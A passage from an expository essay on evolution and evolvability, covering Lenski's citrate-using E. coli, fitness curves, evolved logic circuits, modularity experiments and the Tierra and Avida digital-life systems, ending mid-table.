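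The third route is to change a gene's switches. In stickleback fish, the gene Pitx1 works in several parts of the body and has a separate switch for the pelvis. Many freshwater populations have lost that switch and therefore their pelvic spines, but the gene still works elsewhere in the body.

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) lists the same three processes as the typical origins of new traits. Most examples have to come from comparing living species long after the trait evolved, but Blount's team could check each step using frozen ancestors of their bacteria.

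### How one population of bacteria came to use citrate

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day someone moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the lab freezes samples it can revive later. The experiment spent about three years in Texas and, according to LTEE's *Return of the coli* (2025), resumed at Michigan State University in September 2025 at generation 82,000.

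The medium also contains citrate, about 12 molecules for every one of glucose. Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that the citrate is there to help the cells take up iron. *E. coli* can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this inability to help identify the species. Around generation 31,000, cells that could feed on it with oxygen present appeared in one population, Ara−3. A couple of thousand generations later, they had become the majority and the whole population had grown several times larger. None of the other 11 populations had gained the ability by generation 75,000.

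*E. coli* already had a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the ancestor didn't use it when oxygen was present. Blount and colleagues sequenced nine citrate-using clones and found the same kind of change in all of them. A segment of 2,933 DNA letters had duplicated, so two or more copies lay end to end.

The new arrangement matters more than the extra DNA. In the ancestor, four genes lie in the order *citG*, *citT*, *rna*, *rnk*. The copied segment runs from near the end of *citG* to just inside *rnk*, so it includes the promoter at the start of *rnk*. With two copies in a row, the promoter at the end of the first copy sits ahead of *citT* in the second. This promoter is active when oxygen is present, so the cells now make the transporter in those conditions too.

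To test this explanation, the team attached genes for light production to each promoter. In oxygen, the original *citT* promoter produced no light, while the new arrangement produced a weak glow. They also put the *rnk* promoter directly in front of *citT* in a cell from the same lineage that couldn't yet use citrate, and the cell gained a weak ability to use it. It took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, far longer than the daily transfers allow, and its advantage over its parent was about 1%. Finally, the team found 13 cells that had lost the ability again, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

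Further duplication then strengthened the trait, and later clones carried up to nine copies of the segment. When the researchers used a small loop of DNA to put many copies of the new arrangement into a cell, the cell grew about as well as a citrate user from generation 33,000.

### The mutations that had to come first

The duplication would have done little for the original strain. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) had already shown this in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* by thawing samples and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate-users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells. Of 270 clones sampled across the population's history, 13 produced a total of 17 new citrate-using mutants, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* puts the total number of cells tested at 40 trillion.

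By generation 20,000 the population had split into three branches. In the replays, 8 of 37 clones from the branch that later produced the citrate-users yielded citrate-using mutants, against 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 from the other two. Blount and colleagues inferred at least two preparatory mutations, one before the branches split and another in the successful branch. They suspected that the gene *arcB* was involved but could not confirm it.

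These earlier mutations could have made the duplication more frequent or more useful. To find out, the team put the finished *citT* arrangement into the ancestor and into a clone from each branch. All grew on citrate, but only the clone from the successful branch grew quickly and reliably. So the earlier mutations made the duplication more useful to the cell, though they may also have made it more frequent.

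The replays also produced the trait by other routes. Among 19 re-evolved citrate-users, eight had duplications with new boundaries, six had an inserted piece of mobile DNA that carried its own promoter, and one had a flipped stretch of chromosome. All 19 had mutations affecting *citT*, and in most, the gene was clearly behind a new promoter.

This fits the argument for reusable parts well. The transporter already existed, so no lineage had to evolve one letter by letter, and many different rearrangements could bring it into use. But all 12 populations started with *citT*, and 11 have still not put it to this use. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, connect the long wait to competition. A lineage had to keep its potential for citrate use until its rivals were improving more slowly. A cell with a 1% advantage would easily lose to one with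 a larger improvement in its use of glucose.

The new trait also changed the environment. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, report that a flask went from effectively one food source to at least five, as cells released by-products that others could eat. Lenski had chosen the medium to minimize such interactions.

### Whether fitness is still rising

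To measure fitness, the researchers mix an evolved population with a rival strain and compare how fast the two multiply together. In Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, they compare two curves from earlier work, each of which fits the first 50,000 generations reasonably well:

$$w=1+\frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431}\qquad\qquad w=(0.00515\,t+1)^{0.0950}$$

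Here *w* is average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. The first curve, a hyperbola, approaches a ceiling of about 1.70. The second, a power law, rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. It gives 1.72 at 60,000 generations, about 2.25 at a million and 4.3 at a billion.

The team then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from nine populations. They left out three populations that the standard test doesn't work on, including Ara−3.

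| Generations | Gain predicted by the hyperbola | Gain predicted by the power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Average fitness rose in all nine populations over both intervals. The power law's predictions were much closer, though still slightly too low. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model that produces a power-law curve. In this model, lineages with different beneficial mutations compete and slow one another's spread, and each beneficial mutation helps less in a cell that is already fitter.

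Fitness is probably still rising. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* says the team is "pretty sure" that fitness has reached an all-time high, but gives no measurement. Ceilings fitted to early data are also unreliable. In *The Boundedness Illusion*, Wiser, Dolson and colleagues fitted the same two types of curve to ten populations of digital organisms, and the curve with a ceiling fitted better every time. When they continued the experiment in 100 new runs, 17 exceeded the predicted ceiling.

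These are gains in competition, which do not imply gains by every measure. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that the choice of fitness measure can change even the ranking of mutants.

These bacteria kept improving for 60,000 generations in an unchanging environment, so a fixed test can't fully explain why other systems stall much sooner. But a 5% gain over 20,000 generations is modest open-endedness, and after more than 75,000 generations only one of the 12 populations had begun to use the other food in its flask.

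### Where the comparison with subroutines fails

A protein drifts through the cell and reacts with whatever fits it, so its effect depends on everything else in the cell. Genes therefore lack the defined input and output that let the rest of a program ignore how a well-written subroutine works.

Most genes also affect several traits, so disabling one can remove body parts that a programmer would expect to be coded separately. Pax6 helps build both the brain and the eye, and *Thirty Years' History since the Discovery of Pax6* reports that mice without a working copy have no eyes or nose and die soon after birth.

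Mutations can also cut across the boundaries between parts. The duplication in Ara−3 cut through *citG* and *rnk*, fused the fragments into a hybrid gene and copied *rna* along with the transporter. It worked because the transporter, the one piece that mattered, was copied intact. This suggests that mutations in an artificial system may not need to operate on a list of separate parts. Copying long stretches that start and end at arbitrary points may be enough, provided working pieces survive often.

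Some introns contain switches that control genes, and introns make exon shuffling easier, but Lenat was wrong to suppose that they store mutation rules. Biologists have found no record in them of which past mutations succeeded. *E. coli* evolved a new way to feed even though its protein-coding genes have no introns.

### How genomes came to be evolvable

In *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007), the geneticist Michael Lynch argues that genomes can come to be built out of parts without natural selection favoring this structure for making evolution easier. He argues that this can happen especially in small populations, where chance can spread mutations that are useless or slightly harmful.

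Suppose a gene has one switch that turns it on in the fin and another that turns it on in the eye. The gene duplicates, and both copies work in both places. A mutation then breaks the fin switch in one copy, which does no harm because the other copy still works in the fin. Later, a mutation breaks the eye switch in that other copy. The animal now has one gene for the fin and one for the eye, so a mutation can change one without affecting the other. The genome has become more modular, even though neither mutation helped the animal.

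Lineages with more evolvable genomes may survive longer and leave more descendants, which would let selection favor evolvability. But that benefit arrives many generations later, while selection among individuals acts immediately. The argument for reusable parts holds either way, because it depends only on the parts existing. If Lynch is right, though, someone designing an artificial system may not have to reward modularity, because allowing mutations to duplicate and break parts could be enough to produce it.

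Adi Livnat challenges the standard account more radically, by questioning how mutations arise. *An abstract model of nonrandom, non-Lamarckian mutation in evolution* (Vasylenko and Livnat, 2026) argues that information built up in the genome over generations influences which mutations occur. Genes that often interact become more likely to change in related ways, without the organism sensing what it needs, as it would in Lamarck's theory. For example, when two distant genes work together, the DNA bends and brings them close, and such genes are more likely to fuse.

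Their main evidence comes from two human mutations. One copy of the haemoglobin S mutation protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. A study that counted new occurrences of this mutation found that it arose more often in sub-Saharan Africans than in northern Europeans. It also arose more often in the gene where it protects against malaria than in a neighbouring gene where the same change gives no protection. A later study reported a similar pattern for a mutation that protects against sleeping sickness.

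The standard view is that mutations are random, meaning that their chance of occurring doesn't depend on whether they would help. This view has strong experimental support. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that bacteria acquire resistance to a virus before they encounter it. The standard view still allows some mutations to be far more common than others. Mutation rates can differ between populations or genes for reasons unrelated to malaria, so the haemoglobin result doesn't show that usefulness caused the difference. Selection could also hardly tune the rate of a single mutation directly, because the mutation is so rare that a gene promoting it would almost never benefit.

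Vasylenko and Livnat accept this last point, but argue that it doesn't apply to information that accumulates through gene interactions. Their computer model selects the better candidates in each generation, trains a small neural network on them and draws the next generation from the network. New variants therefore reflect combinations that worked before. They say that the model is not realistic biology and doesn't outperform existing algorithms. The model shows that the idea is coherent, but not that genomes work this way. If they do, Lenat was wrong about introns but partly right that past success guides mutation.

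### Whether life simply had more attempts

Perhaps life got further because it had vastly more trials. Testing the $10^{44}$ creatures in Baum's estimate would take a computer $3 \times 10^{27}$ years at a billion tests per second. His estimate may be too high, since William Whitman and colleagues estimated in 1998 that the world's bacteria and similar microbes produce about $1.7 \times 10^{30}$ new cells a year, or roughly $6 \times 10^{39}$ over 3.5 billion years. But even a ten-thousandth of Baum's number would be far too many for a computer to test.

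In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. They are interested in intelligence, so they count nervous systems rather than microbes. A rough calculation along their lines starts with $10^{19}$ living insects with up to a million neurons each. Simulating those neurons for a billion years, at only a thousand operations per neuron per second, would take about $3 \times 10^{44}$ operations. A supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second would need around $10^{19}$ years.

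Shulman and Bostrom argue that researchers could need many orders of magnitude less computation than such totals suggest, because they could select directly for intelligence, which evolution did not do, and skip long lifespans. They also warn that the total could be misleadingly low. Our own history may have been extraordinarily lucky, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to do the calculation.

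The number of trials is also hard to interpret without knowing what one trial can change. There are about $10^{44}$ different DNA sequences of 73 letters, so $10^{44}$ blind guesses could cover all of them, but only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences for a whole gene. The segment that duplicated in Ara−3 is 40 times longer than 73 letters. Evolution avoids blind guessing because selection keeps partial gains and duplication copies what already works, but we can't tell from the number of creatures how much each contributed.

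Lenski's flasks allow a fairer comparison. Each holds about 500 million cells at the end of the day, so Ara−3 produced a little over 2 trillion cells before citrate use appeared. By generation 75,000, each of the other populations had produced more than 5 trillion without evolving it. One success in 12 populations doesn't rule out luck by itself, but the replays make luck a poor explanation, because the chance of success depended heavily on which clone the researchers thawed.

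Scale still matters. Evolving *citT* probably took an enormous number of trials, which a lineage that inherits the gene doesn't have to repeat. The effects of trials and inherited parts are hard to separate in the history of life, because both accumulated together, but much easier to separate in simulation.

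## Logic circuits evolved with and without reusable parts

Logic circuits are convenient for testing the argument about reusable parts because an experimenter can list a circuit's output for every possible input and compare this list, called a truth table, with the one the task requires. Since the early 2000s, researchers have evolved logic circuits and similar small neural networks to find out when working parts appear and what difference they make.

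### One gate that can build all the others

A NAND gate (short for "not and") takes two bits. It outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Other common functions need only a few of these gates:

| Function | Output is 1 when | Built from NAND |
|---|---|---|
| NOT x | x is 0 | x NAND x |
| x AND y | both are 1 | NOT (x NAND y) |
| x OR y | at least one is 1 | (NOT x) NAND (NOT y) |
| x XOR y | the inputs differ | (x NAND m) NAND (y NAND m), where m is x NAND y |

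NOT, AND and OR are enough to build a circuit for any truth table. For each row that should output 1, an AND joins the inputs, with a NOT on every input that is 0 in that row, so the result is 1 for that row only. Joining these pieces with OR gives the whole table.

This recipe guarantees that a circuit exists, but a blind search may never find it. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and a standard design uses 68 NAND gates. Addition is one of more than $10^{177{,}554}$ possible functions with that many inputs and outputs.

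### A growing library of circuits

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes a program that evolved an 8-bit adder starting from a single NAND gate. The program had a list of needs to meet, such as negation, comparison and the addition of numbers up to eight bits long. At each step it picked up to 12 components, wired them together at random without loops, and tested the results. If a circuit came closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or did the same job more efficiently, the program stored it so that later steps could use it as a single component.

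On the way to a 2-bit adder, the program first built NOT, AND and XOR from NAND, and then a full adder, which adds three bits: one from each number and one carried over from the previous column. It later combined an AND circuit with a full adder and stored the result as TECH-712. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the AND circuit computes the carry from the right-hand column, which is 1. The full adder adds this to the left-hand column and gets 10, the first two digits of the answer, 100. TECH-712 didn't compute the last digit correctly, but the program kept it because it was a useful approximation to a 2-bit adder. Adding an XOR circuit fixed the last digit. In another case, the program made a 4-bit adder by joining a full adder to a 3-bit adder. The circuit also contained a second 3-bit adder that did nothing.

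Within 250,000 steps, the most complex circuits included a 4-bit adder, a test for whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and an XOR of eight inputs, though no single run found everything. Arthur and Polak then cut the list to needs that seemed useful for building adders. With this list, the program found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps, while some runs with more general needs took over 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit adder. A step can involve many tests, so these figures understate the number of trials.

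When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the shorter list of needs, the program didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The list still included a 1-bit adder, and three of those plus an OR circuit make a 2-bit adder, but the random search didn't find that arrangement without a reward for the stage in between. Avida, a virtual world of self-copying programs, showed a similar dependence on rewards for simpler functions.

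The intermediate needs also had to be relevant. When Arthur and Polak replaced them with random truth tables of the same size, the program did worse. It also often failed to build complicated random targets when given the standard intermediate needs. Adders suit this method because a large adder repeats the pattern of a small one.

The program had two ways to keep its library from filling with useless entries, the problem Baum wanted to solve with an artificial economy. It dropped circuits that met no need and that no current circuit used. It also made half of its random draws from a small group containing the NAND gate and circuits that met a need exactly. Most stored circuits still made poor building blocks, but a few were very productive. After the program found OR, for example, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs.

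These results are good evidence that a library can work, but they don't measure how much it contributed. Every run could store circuits, and Arthur and Polak report no comparison with a program that had the same needs but no storage. They correctly say that random combination would have had a negligible chance of finding the 8-bit adder, but evolution without a library can still keep partial gains. A fair control would let the program enlarge an unfinished circuit one gate at a time, because switching off storage alone would limit every circuit to 12 gates, and a standard 2-bit adder needs 14.

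Removing the full adder from the list took away a test but didn't change the program's ability to store parts. The failure over a million steps therefore shows how much this library depended on tests for its parts.

### Changing the goal every 20 generations

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved circuits without any library. Each genome was a string of bits describing how a small set of NAND gates connected, and a circuit's fitness was the fraction of inputs for which it gave the right output. In some runs the goal never changed. In others it switched every 20 generations between two functions:

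$$G_1=(x\ \text{XOR}\ y)\ \text{AND}\ (z\ \text{XOR}\ w)\qquad G_2=(x\ \text{XOR}\ y)\ \text{OR}\ (z\ \text{XOR}\ w)$$

The two goals require different outputs for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but both need the same two XORs. Kashtan and Alon called these modularly varying goals. Under a fixed goal, evolution produced circuits in which the gates for one XOR were mixed in with the other gates. When the goal switched between the two, evolution produced separate XOR modules that fed a third module, and a small change to the third module turned AND into OR.

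They measured this separation with a score called *Q*, which compares the links inside modules with the number expected by chance:

$$Q=\sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *L* is the total number of links, $l_s$ is the number inside module *s*, and $d_s$ counts the link ends attached to that module. Two triangles joined by one link have seven links in all. Each triangle has three internal links and seven link ends, so *Q* is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Treating the whole network as one module gives 0. Because *Q* also depends on a network's size and number of links, Kashtan and Alon rescaled it so that 0 meant no more modular than comparable random networks and 1 meant as modular as possible:

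$$Q_m=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}}-Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

Switching goals also made evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, counted how many generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. Switching between goals with shared subproblems gave the largest speed-up, and harder goals benefited more. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) restated the result in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. If $T_{FG}$ is the time taken under a fixed goal and $T_{MVG}$ the time under varying goals, then

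$$S=\frac{T_{FG}}{T_{MVG}}\ \propto\ T_{FG}^{\,0.7\pm0.1}$$

If the exponent is 0.7, a goal that takes a thousand times longer than another under fixed conditions takes only about eight times longer when the goals vary.

The 2009 model offers an explanation. Under a fixed goal, a population spends much of its time on plateaus, where mutations make little difference to fitness. A plateau for one goal can be a steep slope for the other, so switching goals gives selection differences in fitness to act on. Repeated switches push the population towards a modular solution that is close to satisfying both goals, though it may not be the best solution for either.

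AMOLF's *Change accelerates stalled evolution* describes a parallel in bacteria. In a 2015 experiment, evolution stalled in each of several constant environments but progressed further when the environments alternated. Fitness peaks in one environment were valleys in another, so bacteria stuck on a peak could start climbing again after a switch.

Changing the goal or environment doesn't always help evolution. In the 2009 model, switching between random goals with no shared structure usually led to confusion instead of faster progress. Petak and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, found that the choice of changing environment strongly affected how their digital populations evolved, as AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025) reports.

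These results support the view that a fixed test contributes to stalls, since the same kind of mutation could improve the circuits much faster when the goals changed. But alternating between two goals doesn't make evolution open-ended. Once a population can switch between them with a mutation or two, further switches bring back old abilities without adding new ones.

### Goals the circuits had never faced

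Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, asked whether populations could also adapt quickly to goals that were new to them. The title comes from Kirschner and Gerhart's theory of how bodies adjust to mutations. In their main circuit example, they changed one module of the goal at a time, from XOR to EQ, which outputs 1 when its inputs are equal. Populations evolved for 100,000 generations, and the goal could change every 20 generations.

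After a few thousand generations, these circuits could often adapt to a familiar goal within a single generation, with only one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. The first group adapted faster because certain positions in the genome acted as switches. In one circuit, changing position 28 or 31 was enough to convert one of the two XOR modules.

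Each mutation still changed one small position in the genome, but a programmer would describe its effects at the level of whole functions. Mutations also did less damage to other modules. A typical mutation's effect on them fell from 0.04 to 0.01 on a normalised scale, while its effect on its own module rose slightly.

For the new goals, Parter and colleagues kept the overall structure the same:

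$$u(x,y,w,z)=f\big(g(x,y),\,h(w,z)\big)$$

In each new goal, one function works on the first pair of inputs, another works on the second pair, and a third combines their results. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions with four inputs and one output have this form, which is less than 1%.

The researchers started populations with equal numbers of circuits from fixed-goal and varying-goal runs, then evolved them toward a new goal. When the goal combined familiar subgoals in a new way, descendants of the varying-goal circuits took over in about 75% of competitions. They also won about 70% when one of the three functions was completely new, such as an AND in place of an XOR. On randomly chosen goals, the two groups were equally likely to win.

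The same experiments gave weaker results with simulated RNA molecules evolved to fold into target shapes. RNA from varying-goal runs won about 68% of competitions when familiar pieces appeared in new combinations, but had no significant advantage when one piece was new. *Facilitated Variation* suggests that the results may be weaker because any RNA that folds into a modular target shape must itself be modular, even if the goal never changes. Logic circuits can meet a modular goal with a non-modular design, so changing the goal can improve them more.

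The adaptable circuits usually used more gates than necessary. When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and slightly penalised large circuits, the circuits became much less likely to produce useful variants within a few tens of generations. A lineage can therefore lose its ability to evolve when nothing in its current environment maintains that ability.

### Modules that appear because connections are expensive

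Biologists don't know how many natural environments change in ways that preserve their subproblems, or whether they change fast enough for this effect to matter. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested an explanation that doesn't require the environment to change. Connections in a brain use material, space and energy, so selection for wiring that uses less of them might produce modules as a side effect.

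They evolved neural networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Each network had to indicate whether target patterns appeared on both sides, and they tested it on all 256 possible images. Some populations evolved under selection for accuracy alone. Others also faced selection for lower connection cost, usually measured as the total squared length of the connections. Connection cost affected selection only 25% of the time, so accuracy mattered more.

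| After 25,000 generations, or after the goal changed | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity, *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

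The tests in the last two rows began with networks that already solved their original task perfectly, so better starting scores don't explain why the networks with less wiring adapted faster.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the most accurate networks at different levels of connection cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed throughout the range, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone didn't produce modules. But the perfect networks with low connection costs were highly modular. Modules still evolved when the researchers randomised the input positions or counted connections instead of measuring their length, so the result didn't depend only on placing the left and right inputs far apart. They found the same pattern in networks evolved to solve several XOR problems, and another group reported it in computer chip designs.

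As in Lynch's account of genomes, modules arise here without selection for future adaptability, but the cause is direct selection for cheaper networks.

Connection costs can also lead to modules within modules. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that networks without such a cost didn't become hierarchical, even on hierarchical tasks. Networks with the cost became both modular and hierarchical, and adapted faster to new environments. Hierarchy helped even after they controlled for modularity.

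This relationship may not hold for all networks. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes networks evolved to forecast chaotic systems. Selection for prediction alone lowered connection costs, but modularity settled in a narrow intermediate range. Lowering connection costs or increasing modularity may therefore help only up to a point that depends on the task.

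### Modularity is not the same as reuse

The networks in the connection-cost experiment had separate modules, but didn't necessarily use any of them twice. The left and right modules recognised different patterns, so they were useful without being reused, like Hora's watch units. In the varying-goal circuits, the same modules stayed useful as the goals changed, but the procedure couldn't store an XOR and copy it whole into a new position. Only Arthur and Polak's program could find a function once and then use it anywhere.

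These experiments test the central claim about the unit of variation less well than they might seem to. Kashtan and Alon changed the schedule of goals, Clune and colleagues added a penalty, and Arthur and Polak changed the list of needs. None of these comparisons varied only whether evolution could move a working part as a whole.

The experiments do, however, weaken the claim that mutations to bits are too small to produce useful novelty. A bit can switch a whole module if earlier evolution has organised the circuit that way. A mutation's effect on the finished system is what matters, and it depends on the encoding and the lineage's history as well as the size of the edit. Changing the goals or penalising connections may provide some of the benefits of a library of reusable parts, although these experiments show this only for small problems.

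The best-supported conclusion is that stored parts help when later problems contain earlier ones and the intermediate solutions are useful enough to keep. Arthur and Polak's adders met both conditions, and the search failed without one important intermediate need.

The researchers also supplied much of the structure. Kashtan and Alon knew that both their goals contained the same XORs. Arthur and Polak knew that full adders lead to larger adders, so their short list gave the search a path they already understood. Deutsch's question about whose knowledge a program contains applies here too, even though nobody designed the individual circuits. *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits* (2020) extended Arthur and Polak's method to several agents building circuits at once, but its goals were also fixed in advance.

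The tests were also unusually informative. A circuit with four inputs has only 16 cases to check, and one with eight pixels as input has 256, so the evaluator could score every response. Even for the much larger adders, Arthur and Polak's program could compare a circuit's complete function with the target. Most problems have no complete list of correct answers, which makes it harder to recognise a useful but unfinished part.

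Ideally, Arthur and Polak would have had the needs come from agents living in an artificial world where adding or comparing numbers was useful. To avoid that complication, they wrote a list of needs instead. As a result, their program could add circuits to its library but could not add needs to the list, which ended at the 8-bit adder.

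## Self-replicating programs: Tierra and Avida

More than ten years before Arthur and Polak wrote their list of needs, the ecologist Thomas Ray tried to evolve programs without such a list. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that selection by a programmer's rules "can never be as creative as natural selection". The organisms in his system, Tierra, are computer programs that copy themselves, and they succeed only by leaving copies. He hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new kinds of animal more than half a billion years ago.

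### How Tierra works

The programs live in a block of memory that holds 60,000 instructions, which Ray calls the soup. Each program occupies a stretch of the soup and has its own simulated processor, and the real computer runs each processor for a short turn. Programs therefore compete for memory and processor time, much as animals compete for territory and food. A program can write only in its own stretch and in one it has claimed for its daughter, but it can read and run code anywhere nearby.

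Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any change breaks it. Ray made two changes to reduce this problem. One was to leave numbers out of the instructions. Most machine languages put numbers, such as memory addresses, inside their instructions, and each different number makes a different instruction. Ray calculates that one version of Redcode, the language of a game in which programs try to destroy one another, appears to have ten instructions but really has about $10^{11}$. Tierra has 32, each five bits long, so flipping any bit produces another valid instruction.

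Ray also changed how programs jump from one place to another. Two of the instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing except serve as labels. A jump followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern. Ray took this idea from proteins, which find each other by matching shapes instead of by exact position. A labelled routine still works if it moves, and any program close enough can call it, so Tierra had reusable parts of a kind from the start.

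When programs fill about 80% of the soup, a procedure called the reaper starts killing them. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper kills the one at the top. Errors move a program up the queue and success at certain difficult instructions moves it down, but the risk of death generally rises with age. Mutations come mostly from copying, which flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Bits also flip at random across the soup, and instructions occasionally execute incorrectly, for example by adding two instead of one.

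Ray wrote the ancestor by hand while debugging the simulator. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which are labels. It finds the labels at its start (1111) and end (1110), subtracts their addresses to get its length, and allocates that much space for a daughter. It then calls its copy routine, gives the daughter its own processor and starts again. A single ancestor fills the soup with about 375 programs in 400,000 executed instructions.

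### Parasites and cheats

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, and a single flipped bit can lead to one. The ancestor's copy routine begins with the label 1100. If a mutation changes this to 1110, it matches the label at the program's end. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those into its daughter.

The daughter has no copy routine, but when it calls one, its processor searches the surrounding memory and may find the routine inside a neighbour. The daughter then reproduces by running the neighbour's code, and it has much less to copy each time. If hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail and the reaper removes them, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

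Ray then found a series of programs that exploited or resisted one another:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copy routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copy routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Second parasite | 51 | Can live alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself and captures the processors of parasites |
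| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only beside similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures their jumps |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copy routine, the hyper-parasite replaces the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with its own. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left communities of closely related programs, in which the social programs evolved.

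Ray had designed none of these relationships, and they needed little new code. The first parasite was the ancestor without its last 35 instructions. Parasites could also increase diversity. When Ray mixed hosts of 20 different lengths and turned mutation off, 8 lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

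Tierra's programs could also change by more than small mutations. Once a community was complex enough, evolution continued without bit flips or misfiring instructions, because parasites made copying errors that moved blocks of code between programs. Tierra still stalled, even though it had callable routines and a crude way to rearrange code.

### Where Tierra stopped

When Ray gave small programs an advantage, replicators became shorter. The shortest one on record that could reproduce without a host had 22 instructions. This kind of progress has a limit, because a program needs some instructions to copy itself.

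Real biological molecules can also stop evolving if only copying speed matters. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith on test-tube experiments in which a viral enzyme copies RNA. From almost any starting point, the RNA evolves into a molecule about 200 bases long that replicates very quickly, and then stops changing.

Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, gave no advantage to either small or large programs. Common program lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. They then jumped to between about 400 and 800 within one or two million instructions, and Ray never saw them move far from that range. When he favoured large programs, lengths usually levelled off in the upper hundreds, although one run passed 23,000. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's programs, which is different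 from their length, and found no growth.

Two communities died out soon after their common programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suspected the mutation rate, which he had not lowered as the programs grew. At his usual settings, a copying error occurs once in every 12 to 31 copies of an 80-instruction program, but once in every one to three copies of an 800-instruction program.

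Ray next tried a richer environment, running Tierra in the 1990s across a network of computers where programs could move between machines in search of spare processor time. He started with a multicellular ancestor, a program that ran as several parallel "cells" of two types. One type handled reproduction and the other gathered information about conditions on other machines. He hoped more cell types would evolve. The two types survived long periods of evolution, but the experiments he described with Joseph Hart in 1998 did not produce a third.

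### Avida and its nine rewards

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began Avida at Caltech in 1993. Like Tierra, it contains programs that copy themselves with errors, but each program has private memory that other programs normally can't read or run. This rules out Tierra's parasites. Avida can also speed up a program's processor when it performs a task chosen by the experimenter. Ray had wanted to avoid rewarding chosen tasks, but doing so lets researchers study how a particular complex ability evolves.

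In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, did this with nine logic functions. Each program could take in strings of 32 bits, and it earned a reward if its output was correct in all 32 positions. Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, performs any logic. The reward for each function depended on how many nand operations it needs:

| Function | Fewest nand operations | Processor speed multiplied by |
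|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU outputs 1 wherever its two inputs are equal. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. A program earned each reward only once in its lifetime, but the rewards multiplied together, so performing all nine functions gave a total factor of $2^{25}$, about 34 million.

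Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could reproduce but performed no logic. Fifteen of its instructions handled copying and the other 35 were filler. The runs lasted about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's speed. Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
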